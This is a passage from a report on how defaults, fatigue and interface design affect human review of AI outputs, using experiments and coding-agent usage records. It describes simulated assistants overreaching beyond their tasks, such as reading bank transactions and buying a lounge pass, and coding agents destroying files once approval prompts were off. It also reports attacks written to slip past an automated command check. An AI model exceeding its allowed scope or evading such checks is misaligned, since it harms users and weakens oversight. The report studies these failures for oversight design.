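Pension records show who stayed with a default but not whether they considered leaving. Caplin and Martin (2012), in *Defaults and Attention*, measured both in a laboratory. In each of 36 rounds, 53 New York University students chose among three options. Each option was a sum of twenty numbers between −18 and 18, written out in words, and the aim was to pick the highest total. The first option was already selected, so a student could accept it with one click. At the end, the researchers drew three rounds at random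 and paid $8 for each one in which the student had picked the best option and $4 for each of the others.

In one block of 12 rounds, students knew that the preselected option had a 33% chance of being best, no better than the other two options. In the other blocks, its chance was 40% or 50%. Caplin and Martin used decision time to measure attention, counting a round as inattentive if the student took eight seconds or less, because only slower decisions reliably did better than accepting the default.

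| Chance that the preselected option was best | Share of rounds that were inattentive | Best option found in inattentive rounds | Best option found in attentive rounds | Best option found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31% | 37% | 63% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 39% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 67% | 58% |

A better default improved results both when students looked and when they didn't. But it also made them less likely to look, and they did much worse when they didn't. Caplin and Martin call this decline in attention the drop-out effect. If the share of inattentive rounds had stayed at 31% when the default improved to 50%, students would have found the best option in about 61% of rounds. They found it in 58%, compared with 55% under the uninformative default, and the 3-point gain over the uninformative default could easily be due to chance. The 61% estimate assumes that students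 who dropped out would otherwise have done as well as those who kept looking, which is probably a little generous. In the published version of the study, Caplin and Martin (2017) conclude that dropping out can completely offset the benefit of a good default.

The examination rule predicts this, since a better default lowers the chance that looking will be worthwhile. The students may even have been right to stop, because finding the best option was worth an average of only 33 cents a round and reading sixty numbers is tedious. In Caplin and Martin's model, a good default always leaves people better off once their saved effort counts as a benefit. That argument doesn't apply to review, because claimants bear most of the harm when a caseworker saves effort.

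The experiment also provides some evidence of effort decay. Across all three defaults, students found the best option in 63% of the first 12 rounds, 51% of the next 12 and 54% of the last 12. Caplin and Martin attribute the drop to fatigue. The students got no feedback, so they could not have learned from experience that effort was pointless.

Requiring an active choice helped a little in a separate experiment, in which 42 students did the task with nothing preselected. When every option was equally likely to be best, in 24% of rounds they still picked one without reading enough to do better than a guess, compared with 31% when the first option was preselected. They found the best option in 58% of rounds, compared with 55% with the preselection. An empty decision box might therefore get a few more caseworkers to read the file.

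An agency could also show the AI's answer as advice without entering it as the decision. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people follow a default more often than equally informative advice, so pre-filling an answer influences people beyond the information it gives them. In another of their experiments, acceptance of the default depended on how closely the chooser's interests matched those of the person setting it, and on how good the chooser's own information was. A caseworker who already knows the claimant's income should therefore be harder to sway.

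Defaults influence people even when they can't avoid the question. Netspar (2020), a Dutch pension research network, tested a form on which people could temporarily raise or lower their pension saving. Everyone saw the options and could easily change the selection, but pre-filling an answer still raised the share who chose it by up to 22 percentage points. A pre-filled "refuse" would likewise keep much of its influence on a caseworker who was required to open each file and press a button.

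People would not necessarily catch more errors if they were shown advice instead of a default. People who follow the AI less often will reject some of its good answers along with the bad ones, and a test that counts only how often people follow a default doesn't measure how many of each they reject.

### Experience with a default that seldom pays off

Caplin and Martin's students never found out how they had done, whereas reviewers do learn from experience, though often slowly. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) tested how experience affects people's willingness to accept a default that rarely benefits them.

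In their first study, 180 people recruited online made 100 choices between two keys, one of which was labeled "recommended default for most users". The default switched sides at random, so only the label showed which key it was. After every choice, participants saw how many points each key was worth. More points meant a better chance of winning a $1.50 bonus.

For about half the participants, the default was always the better key, by 0.1 points. For the others, it worked like insurance. The other key paid 1 point more than the default in 90% of trials and 10 points less in the remaining 10%. On average, rejecting the default changed the payoff by

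0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points

so accepting it was still the better policy, by the same small margin as in the first group.

Participants chose the default in 88% of trials when it was always better, but in only 36% when it worked like insurance. Someone who ignored the label would have chosen it half the time, so the recommendation put people off. About 73% of participants accepted the default on the first trial. In the insurance group, acceptance fell to about 25% within 20 trials and later recovered to about 40%.

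The second study, with 165 people, used a default in the stricter sense, with the recommended option already selected. Participants could keep it by pressing "Next", but the button was disabled for the first two seconds so that nobody would keep the default just to save time. Acceptance began at 90%. In the insurance group, it had fallen to 38% by the third trial and averaged 33% over all 100 trials. Preselection made the default more popular at the start, but this advantage disappeared almost immediately.

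Roth and colleagues explain this by people's reliance on a small number of past cases when they decide. In the simplest version of their model, a person recalls five earlier trials at random and picks whichever option did better in them. If rejecting the default leads to a loss in 10% of trials, the chance that five trials contain no loss is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Rejecting the default did better in those samples, so the model predicts that people will accept it about 41% of the time, not far above the 36% and 33% in the two studies.

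Participants who responded strongly to the latest result were not noticeably less likely to accept the default in the final 20 trials, so the data don't support another possible explanation, that a minority of participants simply reacted to the latest result. First impressions persisted to some extent, as participants who accepted the default in the first two trials were also more likely to accept it at the end.

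Opt-out review follows the same pattern. Leaving it on takes the caseworker a few minutes on nearly every draft and occasionally prevents a serious mistake. At the agency's 2% error rate, 90% of samples of five drafts contain no error. If the rate were 1%, 95% would contain none, so someone who judged review by five remembered cases would keep it on only about 5% of the time.

The small-sample account and the examination rule both predict less checking as errors become rarer, but they imply different remedies. Under the rule, a large enough penalty for missed errors makes the caseworker look again. If people rely on small samples, a larger penalty has no effect in the 95% of samples that contain no error. Planting errors so that people encounter them more often should work better. If this raised the error rate to 20%, about two-thirds of samples would contain at least one.

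For pre-filled answers, experience has the opposite effect. Accepting the AI's draft saves effort every time and is wrong only 2% of the time, so accepting looks like a good habit in most samples of five. The same reliance on small samples could therefore weaken a default of reviewing and strengthen a default of accepting within one office.

The experiment differs from review in several ways, one of which limits the result a good deal. The keys switched sides, so participants could consistently reject the safe option only because the label identified it. Roth and colleagues expect a default to backfire only when people need the label to tell the options apart. If the safe key had always been on the same side, their fuller model predicts that people would choose it 46% of the time on the last trial when it was the default and 40% when it wasn't, but they didn't test this. In real software,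 "review" and "skip" are easy to tell apart whatever the default is, so opt-out review probably still increases checking somewhat. The quick erosion is more likely to carry over than the backfiring.

Participants also saw after every trial what the other key would have paid, including the losses they had avoided, whereas a caseworker who skips a check may learn of the error months later or never. Skipping would then look even better than it did in the experiment, and the partial recovery seen in the first study would be less likely.

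### From enrolment to effort

Most research on defaults concerns decisions that take effect without further action. An employee who is automatically enrolled in a savings plan keeps saving without doing anything, because the payroll system makes each contribution. Opt-out review of AI outputs is different because a caseworker still has to carry out each review, and the queue grows if they do nothing.

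The enrolment studies are therefore most useful for predicting coverage, and for standing settings, where one choice decides many later cases. Suppose a random 40% of drafts reach a caseworker under opt-in review, and the caseworker catches 70% of the errors in them. If an opt-out default adds the average 27 percentage points, 67% of drafts reach the caseworker. The agency then catches more errors than before only if the caseworker still catches more than about 42% of the errors in those drafts. The 2019 meta-analysis helps predict the share of drafts reviewed but not the detection rate, because its outcomes are choices such as whether people enrolled or how much they gave.

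One of its two negative results comes from a study in which following the default took effort. Narula, Ramprasad and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing Colonoscopies?*, followed 81 patients aged 60 to 70 who were due for a repeat colonoscopy, an unpleasant examination that requires preparation at home. Some received the clinic's usual letter asking them to call for an appointment. Others received a letter with a preset date and time, which they could confirm, change or cancel. Of the patients who had to make their own appointment, 85% attended (35 of 41), compared with 63% of those with a preset one (25 of 40).

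The difference remained among patients who had called the clinic to confirm or change the appointment, with 97% attending under opt-in and 79% under opt-out. Narula and colleagues suggest that the preset date felt controlling and made patients more anxious, while those who arranged their own visit had committed themselves to it. Roth and colleagues suggest instead that patients remember earlier appointments that were painful and found nothing. The study measured neither anxiety nor memory, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, and the article doesn't say that the clinics assigned patients at random.

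Other screening programmes have had the opposite result. Mehta (2024), in *Applying Principles of Behavioral Economics to Colorectal Cancer Screening*, reports participation rates of 29% under an opt-out approach and 10% under an opt-in one. Most patients in the colonoscopy study came whichever letter they got, perhaps because they all had a doctor and had been through the procedure before. A default could therefore raise attendance less among them than in a group where only a tenth take part.

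The same may be true of reviewers. Where almost nobody asks for a check, opt-out review could raise coverage a lot, even if some of the extra checks are poor. Where conscientious caseworkers already choose which drafts to examine, the default adds fewer checks and may replace a choice they felt committed to with a queue set by someone else. Caseworkers can't stay away as the patients did, but they can open a file and approve it unread, and this would still be counted as a completed review.

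## Controlled experiments with people who review AI output

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, so they can measure how many errors reviewers notice. The number of completed reviews doesn't show this. Researchers can also randomly vary one feature of the review, such as how much work it takes to disagree, and see whether reviewers catch more or fewer errors.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

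Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on Claude Code, the company's AI agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic was about to replace these requests, for many users, with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers for the experiment through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

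Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the check. They caught about 15% of the commands that it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. If people behaved the same way with the check in place, adding a human reviewer after it would raise the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

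The prompts had a safe default, since no command ran until the tester approved it. But doing nothing also held up the work, and approving was an easy way to continue.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of effort decay, but fatigue seems to explain only a small share of the misses. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and missed about 874 instead of 910. Turan's simulated reviewer began by catching everything and never caught less than 20%, so these testers did worse at the start of a session than the simulated reviewer did when exhausted.

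The fall could also reflect differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If the placement depended on how quickly a tester worked, those who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the result. Testers had less reason to look because they had no code of their own to lose, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could select careful reviewers in the first case but not in the second.

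The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check or tester that blocked every command would score 100%, so the 89% would be more informative alongside the share of harmless commands that the check blocked. Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify a change to its own product, so it also had a commercial interest in the result. If the planted commands resembled the examples that the company used to develop the check, the check's score would have been inflated. There is some outside evidence that the check works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks intended to get past it, and the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. No people took that test, so it doesn't show how the check compares with human reviewers.

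That gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain, though the exact figures are less reliable than the direction. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This may be good advice if people read a few important prompts more carefully than dozens of routine ones, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### When disagreeing takes more work

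People catch far more errors when checking is their whole task and errors are common. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

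The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants only had to flag a wrong value, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. The results cover only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

Participants who had to enter the right value flagged fewer values than those who only had to flag errors. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the flag-only group, and there was no reliable difference in a model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

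In the examination rule, the extra typing raises k, the burden of disagreeing, so the rule predicts that participants will examine less. But the result could have occurred even if they didn't. They may have examined the values just as carefully and flagged one only when they felt surer. Having to find the right value might also have shown some of them that the AI's value was correct. The result is still more direct evidence that ease matters than the 2019 meta-analysis of defaults, because Beck and colleagues changed the amount of work and kept the rest of the task the same.

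The extra work can do harm even when accuracy stays the same, because accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose that requiring a correction lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the benefits agency by 3 percentage points. For every 1,000 drafts, the caseworker would miss 0.6 more wrong ones and challenge about 29 fewer good ones. Accuracy would rise considerably. But if a colleague rechecks every challenged draft, most of those false alarms would have taken only some time, whereas the missed error might leave a claimant without money.

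The early errors made no clear difference. Under the examination rule, someone who had just seen three wrong values should have expected more and looked harder. Perhaps participants already had firm views about AI, or judged each table afresh, as Beck and colleagues suggest. They may also have missed some of the early errors and so had little to learn from. Telling reviewers the error rate avoids this problem if the figure is right. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, out of a possible nine, when its instructions put the error rate at 3% although the true rate was 30%. People may not respond so strongly, but a supplier's overstated accuracy figure could plausibly lead them to check less too.

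The bonus made no clear difference either, but it was a weak test of incentives because participants had much less at stake than a caseworker who risks a reprimand. The most accurate tenth of participants received £0.75 each, so the average participant could expect 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee.

The kind of error mattered much more than any of these changes. Participants caught 82% of values with a misspelling or an invented number, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions. On one table, the AI's value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Similarly, a caseworker would notice a mistyped income more easily than a misapplied rule about which income counts.

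Time was a poor measure of scrutiny. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better in the model that accounted for other differences between people. Attitudes were a better indicator. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey, and those who were sceptical of AI and automation later caught more errors. They also raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so an agency can't assume that making its caseworkers more suspicious would have the same effect.

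Ten tables are too few to show how people would behave after reviewing hundreds. The software also didn't record the order in which each person saw the tables, and no group worked without AI values. No answer was preselected, so the experiment tests how the effort of disagreeing affects people but not how preselecting an answer would.

The contrast with the coding testers is still useful. More than half of the scored values were wrong, and participants were asked about each one directly on screen, whereas the testers encountered one dangerous command while doing other work. A detection rate from a test full of errors would probably far overstate how well the caseworker catches errors when only one draft in 50 is wrong.

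### When the AI states how sure it is

An AI system's output can also include the probability that it is right, which gives a reviewer some idea of where to look. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested how people use this information. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and for each statement they saw a probability from the AI model GPT-4o that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of statements given a 70% probability were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

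The analysis depends on a function called V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability of x that the statement is true. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

Following the AI gives the right answer 70% of the time when x is 0.7, and also when x is 0.3, because following it then means answering "false". If V(x) is higher than this accuracy, people improve on the AI at that level of confidence, and if it is lower, letting them decide makes the results worse.

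In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

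People spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certain to be true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. Averaged over all statements, the reduction was much smaller. In the second stage, people who saw the AI's probabilities spent about 45 seconds on each statement and used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 48 seconds and 69% for those who saw none.

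The examination rule predicts this pattern, but the lost effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own judgment by about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI confidently rated false. Participants' overconfidence did more harm. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

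The fact-checkers overruled the AI too often, whereas the coding testers approved almost everything. One reason may be that the fact-checkers had to enter their own answer, while the testers only had to accept or refuse what the agent proposed. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement, which few reviewers do.

In the second stage, 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs:

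| Who decides | What people see about each statement | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three broad AI probabilities | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact AI probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual AI probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact AI probability | 74.9% |

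V(x) had predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points, which supports using it to compare designs. In the best design, the AI's answer stood when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and a person decided the rest. This did 2.6 percentage points better than having people decide every statement with the same information, and it cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Athey and colleagues had argued that an organisation might gain by weakening its AI to keep people making an effort. Here, withholding the AI's probabilities lowered accuracy when people decided every statement and made no clear difference when they decided only the uncertain ones.

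The best design is a form of opt-in review in which the AI's uncertainty triggers the request. It did better mainly because it stopped people from overruling good answers. Shorter queues can't explain the advantage, because everyone had only eight statements to work through under each design.

Agarwal and colleagues then recalculated the results for a newer AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. On its own, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people decided every statement after seeing its probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best mixture would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, barely better than the model alone. The calculation involved no new participants and assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they had to one from GPT-4o. The model may also be more accurate than these figures suggest, because the researchers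 examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

The result depends on the AI system's stated probabilities being reliable. If the system states 95% when it is right only 80% of the time, many errors end up among the cases that nobody reviews. Even a well-calibrated system's rare errors can go unreviewed in this way. Average accuracy on statements about Wikipedia facts also counts every mistake as equally serious. A benefits agency might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy in return for fewer wrongful refusals, by sending every refusal to a person and automating only confident approvals.

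### Advice shown unasked and advice on request

Fact-checkers saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, which raises the question of whether people should have to ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in all. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

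In one experiment, with 843 participants, those with access to AI could request its advice on each question. In another, with 853 participants, the advice appeared automatically. Both experiments also had groups without AI, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
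|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Wrong advice did nearly as much harm when people had to request it as when it appeared automatically, probably because almost everyone requested it. Participants who were not paid for accuracy requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions, and those who were paid requested it on 4.5. Showing advice only on request therefore made little difference to what most people saw. Accuracy was slightly lower when advice appeared automatically, but this comparison is between two separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups.

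The payments made people somewhat more careful, but participants with money at stake still got 79% of the questions wrong when the advice appeared automatically. They got 14% right and declined to answer 7%. They lost an average of about 6.5 cents a question, compared with less than 1 cent for those without AI. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to AI raised people's average self-reported confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when there were no payments.

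A caseworker who isn't sure can refer the file to a colleague or ask the claimant for another document, which is closely equivalent to declining to answer. If a fluent AI draft makes caseworkers feel that they know enough, they may stop doing either and miss the errors those checks would have caught. The film questions can't show how large this effect would be with an AI that is right 98% of the time, which Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question.

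Better advice can help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on people who checked debt cases for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. With the assistant, people worked faster and made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Hiding an AI's advice until a reviewer asks for it may therefore protect against bad advice but also lose the benefit of good advice. If asking takes one click, hiding the advice may have neither effect.

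### Standing rules and approval of each action

A standing setting would reduce the number of prompts and let people decide while they are still fresh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. These 7 counted as overreach and included reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

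One group had to approve or refuse every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Before the day began, each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
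|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than people who approved every action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 32) after adjustment for the action and its place in the day. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

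Participants' rules rarely decided in advance whether an action could run. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. "Ask" probably looks like the cautious choice to someone setting rules, but how cautious it is depends on how carefully the person answering the prompt decides.

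Private information is the clearest example, because every private-information action in the script was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of them without hindering the assistant's tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and most of them later let the assistant read bank transactions and private messages. Wanting to decide later was reasonable, because participants couldn't have known what the script contained. But they were also prompted about 56 overreach actions to which they had said "never" before the day began, and they approved 24 of them.

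The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Those who felt strongly about an action may have chosen "never", leaving the more relaxed participants to answer the prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because requiring approval for each action also did better when the comparison covered all overreach, including the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have set up a safeguard feel that it has already done part of their job.

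Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates for overreach prompts fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, and their order stays the same.

The automated review also provides a small test of whether people look harder when a larger share of what they see is wrong. The AI model passed all 7 overreach actions to the participants, along with 3 necessary ones, so 70% of the prompts in that group involved overreach, compared with 39% for people who were asked to approve every action. Yet the group with automated review approved slightly more of the overreach, almost half of it. Participants may not have realised how selective their prompts were, and ten prompts might be too few to tell.

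One flaw in Yan's study is that, after the initial random assignment, recruitment continued for the standing-rules group alone to bring it up to size. The first sample had only 16 people with rules, but the gap between them and people who approved every action was similar, at 25 points. The session took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. Over months of use, fewer prompts might leave people less tired. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

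### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compared opt-in with opt-out review. To do so, researchers would randomly assign people to one or the other and give both groups the same planted errors. They would then measure the share of all planted errors that each group caught, counting errors in unreviewed outputs as missed. A limited search found no such experiment, although one may exist.

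Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* comes fairly close to testing a review default, because it varied whether people could change an AI's answer. In the experiment, 292 people did a prediction task and could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. Only one of two groups could adjust the recommendation. The two sources were about equally accurate, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024). People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in their predictions, but less accurate. An option to intervene can therefore make people more willing to use an AI system without improving its results. The experiment compared no review with optional changes, so it can't show what happens when review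 becomes the default.

The coding testers give a rough idea of how much the length of a queue might matter. In the earlier comparison, opt-out review sends 90% of drafts to the caseworker and opt-in review sends 10%. If the caseworker catches 5% of the errors in the long queue, like the testers after 50 prompts, and 17% in the short one, opt-in review catches more errors overall when the selected drafts contain more than about 26% of all errors (0.90 × 0.05 ÷ 0.17). But if people examine selected drafts no more carefully than others, those drafts must contain over 90% of all errors for opt-in review to catch more.

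The answer therefore depends mostly on whether people look harder at drafts that have been picked out for them, and the evidence is mixed. Fact-checkers spent more time on statements the AI was unsure about, but Yan's participants were no stricter when a larger share of their prompts involved overreach. Software made the selection in both experiments, so it remains unclear whether people would look harder if they or the claimant had requested the review.

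*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a design in which an AI forecast appears automatically in some rounds, while in others participants must type a code of four or six characters within ten seconds to see it. Researchers could adapt this design so that the code opens a full case file for review instead of a forecast. The experiment would then show how much a small amount of work reduces requests for the file, and whether the people who still request it examine it more carefully.

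If the true detection rates were 14% and 20%, such an experiment would need about 600 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. With one planted error per person, as in the coding study, that means about 1,200 participants. Giving each person ten planted errors would take far fewer people, but errors would then be common, and reviewers might read more carefully than they do at work.

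## Records of how programmers review coding agents

Programmers usually review the work of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, at two points. First, they answer permission prompts before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Later, the finished code often goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another programmer can comment on, approve or send back before it joins the main version.

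Both kinds of review leave records. The agent's software can log each answer to a prompt, and public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, display every review with its date and comments. The records are large. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and it estimates that average use of the tool is 20 hours a week. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

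Permission prompts are a form of opt-out review, because they keep appearing until the user switches them off. The records show how many people turn off a default review step when doing so takes a click or two. They are much weaker evidence of how often users catch errors, because nobody planted errors in this everyday work or randomly assigned users to a default.

### How people leave the prompts

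Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which outline its intended work. They are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have a reason to.

The 39% isn't a detection rate either, since a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and reading one can change the whole task, so the examination rule predicts that users will scrutinize plans more than commands. At the benefits agency, the caseworker would similarly check once how the AI intends to count income, rather than only checking the hundreds of drafts that depend on it.

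Many users have stopped most of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allowed some type of command to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that turns off all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

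"Always allow" rules are often broader than they look. Someone who clicks "always allow" to run one harmless test may also have approved every Python program the agent writes afterwards. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of all users with such a broad rule could be from about 24% to 48%.

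Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They warn that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that the products offer no principled way to narrow it again. An expiry date on these permissions would help. For example, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session.

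Some people have lost files after turning off approval prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, ranging from confirmed harm to security flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to make a good decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. Restoring the prompts would do little for these users, because even a careful reader couldn't see the danger.

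The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin with prompts off. This similarity is not evidence that the prompts make no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, and people post only about problems they notice and find worth describing.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages, to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt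 because they can refuse a bad one.

Watching the agent could plausibly make up for the lost approvals, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that it does. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, corrective interruptions rise only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones. The records also don't show how many interruptions were needed.

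Monitoring can also reveal harm too late to undo it. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the timing. Yet in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data or work. Public reports probably overstate how quickly people notice, since unnoticed damage seldom gets reported. Monitoring seems a reasonable replacement for approval when an agent edits code with a saved history, but a poor one when it deletes the only copy of a file.

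The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became less vigilant. People who complete 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the tool from the start than those who stopped using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Some of them might have chosen automatic approval on the first day if they had known about it.

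On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. In about 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it seeks approval before an action. This kind of review happens only when the AI requests it, so it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. People are also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

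Programmers' accounts suggest that some have moved to monitoring and others have mostly stopped checking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Respondents could name several ways of overseeing an agent. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected it, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. But 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read none of the code and shipped it once a test succeeded.

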